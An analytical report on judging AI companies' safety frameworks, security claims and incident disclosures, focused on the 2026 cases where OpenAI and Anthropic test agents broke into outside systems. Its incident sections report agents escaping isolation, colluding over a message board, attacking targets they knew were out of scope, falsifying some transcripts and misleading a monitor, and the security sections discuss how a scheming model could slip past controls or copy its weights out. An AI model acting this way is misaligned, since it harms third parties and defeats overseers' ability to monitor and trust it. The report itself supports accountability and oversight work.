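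A reasonable argument for such conditions is that if the most careful company stops alone, less careful ones may overtake it and leave the public no safer. A company that would never pause alone is also more honest if it says so. But competitors will nearly always be doing something risky, so a pledge that depends on what they do may never take effect. The institute noted that when Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, they made it conditional on companies in several countries stopping together. They did not define what would trigger the pause or who would judge when to end it.

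Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to treat the reviewers' harsher judgments with caution. The policy changes are easier to verify, because a rater can compare the old and new policies.

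### Comparing versions of a policy

A rater should start by collecting every version of a company's policy, with its date. Anthropic makes this fairly easy by listing its versions on one page, with reasons for the changes and, for several versions, a "redline" that marks altered wording. It lists no redline for version 3.0, the most important revision, although it explained its reasoning separately. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a redline would be of limited use, and the rater has to find each old promise and look for its replacement.

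Observers can then compare the trigger, safeguard, decision-maker and verb in each rule. The September 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0) strengthens some parts of the policy but leaves others harder to judge.

| Part of the rule | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for misalignment | "Exploratory" and for illustration only | A tracked threshold with conditions for accepting the risk |
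| Internal use covered | Large-scale rollouts, once a model reached certain thresholds | "High-risk" deployment |
| Acceptance without further safeguards | No formal conditions for misalignment | Possible if harmful tendencies are very unlikely |

The first change is a clear improvement, since an illustration doesn't commit the company to anything. The second may or may not be an improvement. SiliconANGLE (2025) described the earlier rule as requiring a review before large-scale internal rollouts. "High-risk" could cover a small group of agents with access to model weights, which "large-scale" would miss. But outsiders could more easily find out how many people use a model than how risky Google DeepMind considers that use.

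Companies' descriptions of their changes need checking too. Anthropic called a May 2025 revision minor, but the revision expanded the group of insiders that one security standard did not have to protect against. In April 2026, it said it was clarifying its threshold for AI research without significantly changing it. Readers had pointed out that the threshold's doubled rate of progress could refer to AI capabilities as a whole or to researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose capabilities, which probably makes the threshold harder to reach, because progress in capabilities also depends on computing power.

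A rater should also note what happened just before each policy change. After finishing its evaluations three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between them from three months to six. Its stated reason, to avoid rushed and lower-quality tests, was sensible, but the change also made another breach less likely. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out the AI R&D-4 threshold was becoming more difficult. Two weeks later it replaced the policy that would have required an affirmative case if a model crossed that threshold. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic was avoiding the requirement, and it had already published a sabotage risk report as a precaution. But a rater has reason to ask whether the new policy's requirements for a model near that threshold are as strict as the old one's.

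The Midas Project's public dashboard, Watchtower, tracks changes to companies' policies and alleged violations. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a pattern in which companies seem to set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Watchtower is a useful starting point, but a rater should check each entry against the original text, as the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows.

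### Decisions made under a policy

A framework is more informative if the company publishes the decisions it makes under that framework, especially those that required it to give something up. OpenAI's handling of its model Astra is a partial example. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent.

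Eleven days later, OpenAI said that a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating. These statements included a trigger, dates, paused work and extra computing use, details that a company with no real process would have trouble inventing consistently.

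The pauses are weaker evidence that OpenAI's framework works as written. The Hugging Face incident also prompted some of them, so the framework may not have been the main cause. The rule calls for OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but some Astra training continued under requirements that the company was still implementing. Whether this complied with the rule depends on what counts as having "specified" safeguards. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but in August 2026 it still described the revision as future work.

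OpenAI's practice has since gone beyond its 2025 rules. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported in November that the company now monitored all internal uses involving tools, whatever the model's rating. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argued that companies should have to document safety before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, and said that a framework to codify this was in progress. The stronger practice is a good sign about the defenses, but until OpenAI writes it into a binding policy, the company can weaken it without breaking a promise.

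The most useful record would cover every decision about internal use, including approvals. For each decision, a company could give the date, the model, the rule it applied, who decided, and whether the use was approved, delayed or refused.

Such a record would let a rater check whether the rules ever delay or stop a deployment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company that takes its policy seriously delays or refuses one internal deployment in five, while a company that ignores its policy approves them all. If the decisions are independent, the serious company has only about a 7% chance of approving 12 in a row, so 12 straight approvals would be about 15 times as likely from the company that ignores its policy. A well-run company might also approve every request because its teams fix problems before asking for permission, so the record should include the conditions reviewers imposed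 and the changes teams made to meet them.

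## Do security disclosures tell us about defenses against a company's own models?

What AI companies publish about security mostly deals with theft. A scheming model doesn't have to break in, so a company could be very good at keeping thieves out and still leave its own agents free to do harm.

### Where the two problems overlap

Some security measures work against both human attackers and a company's own models. The examples below come from plans that Anthropic published in October 2024 and from its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), an account of its security work.

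| Measure | Against a thief | Against a scheming model |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary access to model weights, with as few permissions as possible | A stolen account opens less | An agent can reach less |
| Central logs, with alerts on access to weights | Can expose an intruder | Can expose an agent, if the alerts cover agents' accounts |
| Computing clusters that block outgoing traffic by default | Makes stolen weights harder to send out | Makes it harder for the model to send itself out |
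| Fake model weights left as bait | Can catch a thief who is searching | Can catch an agent that goes looking |
| Laptops bought directly from vetted manufacturers | Makes tampering harder | Very little |
| Sweeps for hidden microphones | Stops eavesdroppers | Nothing |

Limits on how fast data can leave a cluster also hinder theft of a model's weights, whether by outside attackers or by the model itself. If the weights take up two terabytes and data can leave at only one megabyte a second, copying them out takes about 23 days, which gives staff a long time to notice.

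Even a security measure meant to stop both thieves and models may need changes before it works against a model. Anthropic planned to grant access to weights only after a prompt on a hardware device, a justification and an employee's approval. The device would hinder a thief, who would have trouble getting hold of it, and an agent, which can't press a button. But an agent can write a persuasive justification, and an employee who gets such requests all day may approve them without much thought. Mandatory code review has a similar weakness if the reviewer is another copy of the model that wrote the code.

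None of these measures does much about a model that deliberately does its assigned work badly. For example, an agent that prepares training data already has the access it needs to corrupt that data.

### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for this kind of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, mostly at the research organization RAND, ranked defenses by the attackers they should stop. In a summary with the same title, the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking.

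| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 proposal for meeting the highest level, describes SL5 as security that could "plausibly" thwart such operations, so even SL5 doesn't guarantee protection against them.

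A scheming model doesn't fit neatly on this scale. Its insider position suggests SL3, but it may hack as well as the attackers in the higher levels and can run as thousands of copies. The scale also measures protection against the theft of weights, not against a model sabotaging research. A claim to SL2 is nearly irrelevant to a rater, but a credible claim to SL3 or above is useful because those levels require controls on insiders.

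Companies rarely claim a specific security level. *Security*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, had to estimate companies' levels because they had not disclosed them. Google DeepMind has come closest to disclosing its level. In 2025 it said it had implemented SL2, and it planned for SL4 once a model could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. Anthropic, which has its own scale, claimed that year to be well protected against organized cybercriminals and corporate spies, roughly the outside attackers in SL3. Under its policy at the time, it planned to add protection against states later. xAI said it could stop a motivated thief who lacked a state's backing, but gave no evidence. OpenAI said it had sufficiently reduced the risk, but did not name the attackers it could stop.

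All of these claims predate the models of 2026. The best-known scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's summer index, doesn't update them because none of its 37 indicators is devoted to information security.

### How Anthropic narrowed a standard

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) includes a security standard for models that might help people build chemical or biological weapons. On May 14, 2025, the company amended a footnote so that the standard no longer had to stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Eight days later, Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) that the standard was in force.

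Anthropic called the revision minor. It explained in a notice that the earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and referred readers to a changelog for details. There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, since people who handle the weights as part of their job are the hardest to guard against, and a company that can't yet stop them does better to admit it. Anthropic also made the change publicly.

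But Anthropic did not say how many employees the exclusion covered, and if the number is large, the change was not minor. Outside thieves also often get in by hacking or bribing an employee, so an exception for insiders weakens the protection against outsiders too. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it could have met the old standard. Under the new wording, it could truthfully claim to meet ASL-3 while promising less security than ASL-3 had required two weeks earlier.

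The exclusion makes defenses against scheming especially hard to judge, since many internal agents work on or near the systems that process weights. If the standard doesn't have to stop an employee with that access, a rater can't assume it would stop a model with the same access. The October 2024 revision of the policy had already moved in this direction by requiring only security. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on that revision, noted that the original had required "containment", which was meant to cover a model copying itself out as well as theft, though not really at ASL-3.

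### What certificates audit

Many technology companies hold a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate or both, because business customers ask for them. Each involves an outside audit.

In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Security is the only required category, and availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year. The company describes the system under audit and specifies its own controls, and the auditor tests those controls on samples. For example, the auditor might pick 25 people who left the company and check whether it closed their accounts on time.

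ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company seeking certification decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks, chooses security controls and documents why it left out any of the standard's other controls. An accredited body then checks that this process exists and that the company follows it. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year.

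Neither audit normally tests whether anyone would notice an agent misusing permissions the company intentionally gave it. If a company gives its coding agents far more access than they need, but a manager approved the access and someone reviews the list every quarter, an auditor could find that the control worked perfectly. The company could write controls for its agents and include them in the audit, but a rater would have to read the full SOC 2 report to know whether it had, and companies usually show that report only to customers under a confidentiality agreement.

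Certificates are also so common that, like published safety policies, they barely distinguish one lab from another. A missing certificate would be more informative.

### Anthropic's changes in 2026

Anthropic's August account is much more relevant to scheming than a certificate, because the company wrote that, besides theft, it now had to contend with "our own models hacking out of Anthropic systems". Anthropic said its main security effort began in early April, when it concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, partly because its own use of autonomous agents had outgrown the usual access controls.

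Several of the changes would hinder a scheming model as well as a thief. Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, required internal services to verify each other's identity, and set its clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. The company published this account after its models had reached outside systems during tests, so it had a motive to appear active on security. But most of the work it describes came before those incidents, and the work was probably too extensive to have been done just for publicity.

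The rest of Anthropic's account is more believable because the company also admitted that the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where it had largely relied on a single layer of defense.

The account gives few numbers, however. "Reducing" the number of accounts could mean going from 500 to 20 or from 500 to 450. Blocking traffic "by default" allows exceptions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many it made. By early summer, most teams had met strict criteria for returning to their usual work, but Anthropic didn't publish the criteria. A rater could ask for all of these details, since they would be of little help to an attacker.

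Anthropic also has its unreleased models try to break out of its sandboxes so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. This is sensible, but a scheming model might find a flaw and not report it. The test therefore needs human testers or another company's model as a check.

### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed that its AI agents had used flaws in other companies' software to get into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's program for outside security researchers. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models (reported in Chowdhary 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

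Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said that the researchers had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. Anthropic's fullest reply appears in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Washington Post's coverage. According to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software and failed. If so, "under 12 hours" covers only the successful part of the attack. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the program's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good practice in security research.

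Both sides have something to gain from being believed, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic wants customers to trust it. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's invitation and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. Stamos thought most companies face the risk from outside software, but that Anthropic could have managed it better.

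The intrusion is good evidence that Anthropic's control over its software suppliers was weak, but poor evidence about the security of the weights, because nobody has shown that the systems Cathedral entered offered a route to them. Business systems still matter for defending against a scheming model, because an agent could learn from meeting transcripts and staff messages which tests are coming or where monitoring is thin. Those records can also contain research secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that, unlike weights, these secrets are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and proposes a separate set of five levels for protecting them.

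Anthropic's monitoring flagged "some" of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access "the same day". This is the most interesting detail for preparedness, because an AI agent moving through a company's systems without permission is close to what a rogue internal agent would look like. "Some" could mean nearly all of the activity or one action in a hundred. Anthropic could make this a useful measurement by publishing what share its monitoring flagged and how many hours passed between the first entry and the first alert.

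### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9. The criminal complaint is only an allegation, and according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), it does not explain what the engineer might have wanted to do with any recordings. OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had "no indications" at that time of improper access to weights, source code or customer data.

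OpenAI believes the engineer installed the device only about two days before its discovery, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which draws on a Justice Department press release. Finding it that quickly is a good sign if OpenAI searches its rooms routinely, and a weaker one if somebody happened to look behind the television. Either way, finding a physical device planted by a person doesn't show whether the company knows what its own AI agents are doing.

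One part of the case resembles the problem of monitoring agents. The complaint alleges that the engineer used a productivity tool to make repeated inquiries about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. The tool evidently kept a record that helped investigators, but there is no public sign that the inquiries raised an alarm at the time. Logs of agents' work also can't help prevent harm if nobody reads them until after it happens.

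### Secrecy and attestation

Companies can fairly object that publishing security details, such as which clusters allow outgoing traffic, helps attackers. When Anthropic published its planned controls in 2024, it said it had balanced transparency against the need to protect sensitive details, and it described the controls only in general terms.

But a company can have outsiders confirm a result without publishing how they got it. Suppose an independent team gets the same permissions as an internal coding agent and tries 60 times to move dummy weights out of a cluster. The team could publish the date, the permissions, the number of attempts and the fact that the defenses stopped 58 of them, and describe the two successful attempts only to the company. Attackers would learn that a way out had existed, so the team could wait to publish until the company had closed it and repeated the test.

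The public would have to trust the testers, much as it already trusts auditors when a company announces a SOC 2 report. To be useful here, though, the tests would have to differ from a SOC 2 audit by including an AI agent with valid permissions among the attackers. An attestation that "security controls operate effectively" would have the same weakness as a certificate, and one that excluded anybody with access to the weights would have the same problem as ASL-3.

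The case for secrecy is also weaker when the attacker is the company's own model. An agent that can search internal documents may be able to find out how the monitors work, even if the public can't. A company that withholds security details to keep them out of future models' training data should therefore be able to say whether its agents can read those details.

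## What have incidents revealed about earlier claims?

A company chooses which tests of its defenses to run and which results to publish, but not when one of its models will escape. In the summer of 2026, outsiders could compare what OpenAI and Anthropic had said about their oversight with how it performed when their models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model tries to hack practice targets, and companies switch off some safeguards to see the most it can do.

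### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with monitoring all of its "standard" internal coding agents, including their written reasoning. But OpenAI's models do more inside the company than write code for staff.

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. OpenAI had meant to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

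In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that the monitors that read agents' reasoning had not been running on these tests. OpenAI had used them on many of its main training runs and on "a significant majority" of its internal coding agents' work. That seems to be less than the earlier claim of all standard agents, though both descriptions could be accurate if enough of the agents were not standard. The earlier claim didn't cover the work that caused the incident, but it wasn't false. A rater could have found the gap beforehand by asking what else OpenAI's models were doing with software tools and who was monitoring that work.

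Missing coverage was only part of the problem, because OpenAI got several warnings anyway. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission and left one another messages | An internal team noticed, but the significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July outage |
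| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service | The security team repaired the service, and the tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
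| July 19–20 | A security tool raised another alert | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to Hugging Face |

In June, a tool detected the problem and staff looked into it, but they let the run continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is only partly reassuring, because the June alert reached staff two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts may therefore matter more than the better monitor. OpenAI had also used lessons from the incident to improve how well its monitor spots this kind of behavior, so a good result on the same incident is less impressive.

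### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI (2026) first described the incident on July 21, calling the test environment "highly isolated" and writing that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The claim of internal discovery is accurate about the July 19 alert, but Hugging Face had locked the agents out six days before that alert and gone public three days before it. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Hugging Face didn't yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection when Hugging Face recognized credentials that OpenAI had found in the agents' files.

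The July account left out the warnings in May and June and the fact that the agents had worked together. It also described the agents as trying to steal the answers to their test. By late August, OpenAI had found that most of them already had the answers. These agents kept attacking because they believed a scorer would check how they had got the answers, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

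OpenAI had labeled its first findings preliminary, and it could not have reconstructed the agents' motives in a day or two. But some of its staff already knew about the late-May sighting and the June alert. If the people writing the July account did not know about them, that would be further evidence that warnings were not reaching the right people.

OpenAI disclosed more in stages, some of it under pressure. Three days after the first account, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions and that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. In August, OpenAI staff revealed at the Black Hat security conference that the activity had begun in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The technical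 report followed on August 26, 36 days after the first account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that the report also described how agents had gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. Staff had already disclosed that access at Black Hat.

OpenAI conceded in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it published the same day, it said only that they "could have". A rater should read both, since the blog post is shorter but contains the franker admission.

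### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also brought in outsiders to study the agents' behavior. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

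The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had joined the unauthorized message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, but some refused.

OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of agents' actions affected the logs its graders and monitors use. But METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it analyzed, apparently by agents testing the method. The two statements may be compatible if OpenAI meant that no agent had altered a log after it was recorded. Even so, someone who read only OpenAI's report would think the records more trustworthy than METR found them to be. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI had reviewed METR's draft and could have addressed the difference in its own report.

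Critics have objected to the terms of the investigation, and some refuse to call it independent:

- OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13. That left out the first warnings in May and the last week of the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions. Whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern was not among them, and neither was how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.
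- The investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had locked the model away.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the investigation, and it allowed only thirty word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning.
- There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

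The power to redact is probably not the most serious of these limits. METR states that, apart from removals disclosed in the report, OpenAI took out nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI also gave METR more access as the work went on. It originally planned a single two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts that it selected itself. After METR pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them nearly everything from the agents on the main message board.

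The narrow scope matters more to a rater. The investigation produced good evidence about how the models behaved, but it did not examine the defenses. The public knows about the missed warnings only because OpenAI disclosed them. Its admissions are believable, but nobody outside the company has checked whether there were other missed warnings.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic believed that its cybersecurity tests were isolated from the internet, and it told its models so. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, it began searching 141,006 test runs in which a model could have got online. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration in test environments run by the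 security company Irregular and a misunderstanding between the two firms.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began its search and notified the affected organizations the following Monday. But the earliest of these incidents happened in April, and neither company noticed for about three months. Anthropic acknowledged that real-time monitoring of the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

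The disclosure is good evidence of Anthropic's openness. The company could probably have kept the incidents quiet, since the two victims it had reached had not noticed anything. OpenAI, by contrast, disclosed its part in a break-in that the victim had already made public and was still investigating. However, Anthropic might not have searched for incidents when it did without OpenAI's disclosure.

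In August, Anthropic began assembling transcripts for METR, which was to investigate the incidents independently. In the process, Anthropic staff found a set of transcripts that the July search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as in July. The transcripts covered many kinds of work besides cybersecurity, including training. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reported in its September assessment that the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

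Preparing for an outside investigation led Anthropic to find an error in its incident count before the investigators had reported anything. Anthropic might have found the fourth incident anyway, but a company has more reason to make sure its records are complete when it expects outsiders to review them. When a company announces how many incidents it has had, a rater should ask whether anyone outside the company was due to check the number.

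The wider search has limits too. Its first stage looked for internet access, so it could miss harm done entirely within Anthropic's own systems. The reviewer was also the same kind of model as the one under review. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reviews actions afterward would have missed the most worrying incident, because the model's reasoning misled the monitor. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught such behavior. The search is therefore fairly strong evidence against further break-ins as blatant as the first four, but weaker evidence against subtler misbehavior.

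### A kinder first explanation

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed more than its count of them. In July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It argued that the models had been told they were in a simulation and arguably had reason to believe it. Anthropic drew some optimism from the newest of the three models, which had stopped its attack once it realized the target was real.

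By September Anthropic had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts, sometimes changing the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The newest model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed.

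Anthropic also conceded that its pre-release checks had given it no warning of misalignment this severe. This tests an earlier claim more directly than the misconfiguration does, because Anthropic publishes the results of those checks in its system cards as evidence of how its models behave. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both problems in those cards.

OpenAI and Anthropic each had to revise their first explanation of their models' behavior, and both original explanations portrayed the model more favorably. Early reports of what happened to the victims proved more accurate. A rater should record a company's first explanation of its model's behavior as provisional and check it again after a few months.

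Both companies also said that the safeguards on their public products would have prevented much of this behavior. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Anthropic estimated that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three of the original incidents. If so, the companies had effective safeguards but were running powerful models without them. Testing a model's full hacking ability requires switching some safeguards off, but such tests can still be monitored.

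METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than the one it had with OpenAI. Anthropic says the agreement runs for eight weeks with an option to extend, includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute, not either company, was the first to disclose the next incident. On August 4, it reported that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organizations. It had run the test 122 times and found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

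According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute's general monitoring had picked up unusual network traffic, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organization disclosed further cases the same day.

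This incident weakened Anthropic's July explanation five days after the company gave it. As Anthropic later noted, the institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, so a misconfiguration could not explain what happened. But the tests ran on the institute's systems and under its monitoring, so the results are evidence about the two models and show almost nothing about how well Anthropic or OpenAI monitors its own agents.

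### Scoring companies that look harder

Ranking labs by their number of known incidents penalizes those that search for incidents. Suppose one lab finds and reports 9 of its 10 incidents in a year, while another finds and reports 4 of its 40. The second lab looks more than twice as safe, although it had four times as many incidents.

Companies respond to such rankings. METR wrote that while drafting its report on OpenAI, it was aware that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of its judgment calls. It stands by its conclusions. If investigators feel this pressure, a company's lawyers surely feel it too.

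Dividing incidents by the number of transcripts searched doesn't make the counts comparable. Anthropic found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, but it could lower that rate by adding millions of harmless conversations to the search. The UK institute's rate, 10 runs in 122, comes from a single difficult test, so comparing the two rates would be meaningless.

A rater can learn more from how each incident came to light.

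| Incident | Who noticed first | Delay before the developer noticed | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | About 8 days from the break-in | Hugging Face, then OpenAI five days later |
| Anthropic's first three | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | About 3 months for the earliest | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's fourth | Anthropic, while preparing for METR | About 7 months | Anthropic |
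| UK institute's tests | The institute | Not a test of the developers' monitoring | The institute |

It is best for a company if its own monitoring catches an incident in progress, less impressive if the company finds the incident later in old records, and worse still if it learns of it from the victim. Axios's *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a case from the same month that appears better for OpenAI. On July 20, the company itself disclosed that it had paused a pre-release model after the model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub.

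Time to detection depends on which event it is measured from. OpenAI grasped what was going on 8 days after the break-in, but almost eight weeks after the agents' first unauthorized internet access in late May, although individual staff had already seen parts of it. The second figure is the better guide to preparedness, because it includes the period when the company could still have prevented the break-in. Raters should also not treat Anthropic's seven months as worse than the record of a company that has never searched its old transcripts, because that company's delay is unknown, and still growing if it has had an incident.

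The time from discovery to disclosure is a separate measure, and it mostly reflects openness. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed quickly, OpenAI a day after it discovered the connection between its agents and Hugging Face, and Anthropic six days after it found its first three incidents. A company that takes longer may have a good reason, such as a flaw that a supplier has not yet fixed.

A rater can judge whether a first report was complete by listing the important facts in the final account and marking those the company already had when it first reported. On this measure, OpenAI should lose credit for leaving out the May and June warnings, but not for getting the agents' motives wrong. Anthropic should lose little for missing the fourth incident, which it hadn't yet found, and more for its confidence about what its models believed.

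Raters should not penalize a company for correcting a claim if it dates and explains the correction. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a dated correction preserves what the organizations knew and when, and that the real failure would be to change a claim silently. Raters can catch silent changes by saving a copy of each account on the day it appears.

A method that ecologists use to count animals can also estimate how many incidents nobody has found. Suppose a company's staff find 12 incidents, outside reviewers searching separately find 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The staff found 6 of the reviewers' 10, or 60%, which suggests that the staff's 12 are about 60% of the total, so the total would be about 20. The two lists together contain 16, so about 4 remain undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same well-hidden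 cases, as they might if both relied on the same model. Anthropic's four incidents are too few for this calculation, and Anthropic ran both searches itself, but a company could have an outside team repeat part of its search without seeing the first results.

Anthropic reviewed its own tests and urged other labs to do the same. If a company has reported no incidents, a rater can ask how many transcripts it has searched, what period they cover and what signs it looked for. If the company hasn't searched any, the rater should record its number of incidents as unknown.

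## What does a false or empty claim cost a company?

When a company has to correct its account of an incident, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026, it loses some credibility with the people who were paying attention. Whether it loses anything else depends on who can hold it accountable for what it said.

A statement becomes a commitment when breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it would. Someone has to find out about the breach and be able to act on it. "We take loss of control seriously" commits a company to nothing, because no conduct would contradict it. If a company promises in a blog post to monitor every internal agent and then doesn't, the likely result is a few critical articles. If it makes the same promise in a document it is legally required to follow, an attorney general can sue.

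### California, Illinois and the European Union

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Its main duties apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). One of the ten topics the framework must cover is the risk from internal use, including a model getting around oversight.

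The duty to comply is the important change, because breaking a voluntary framework used to be only embarrassing. But each company still decides what to promise, and it can weaken the promise later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law may even encourage loose wording like xAI's "may utilize".

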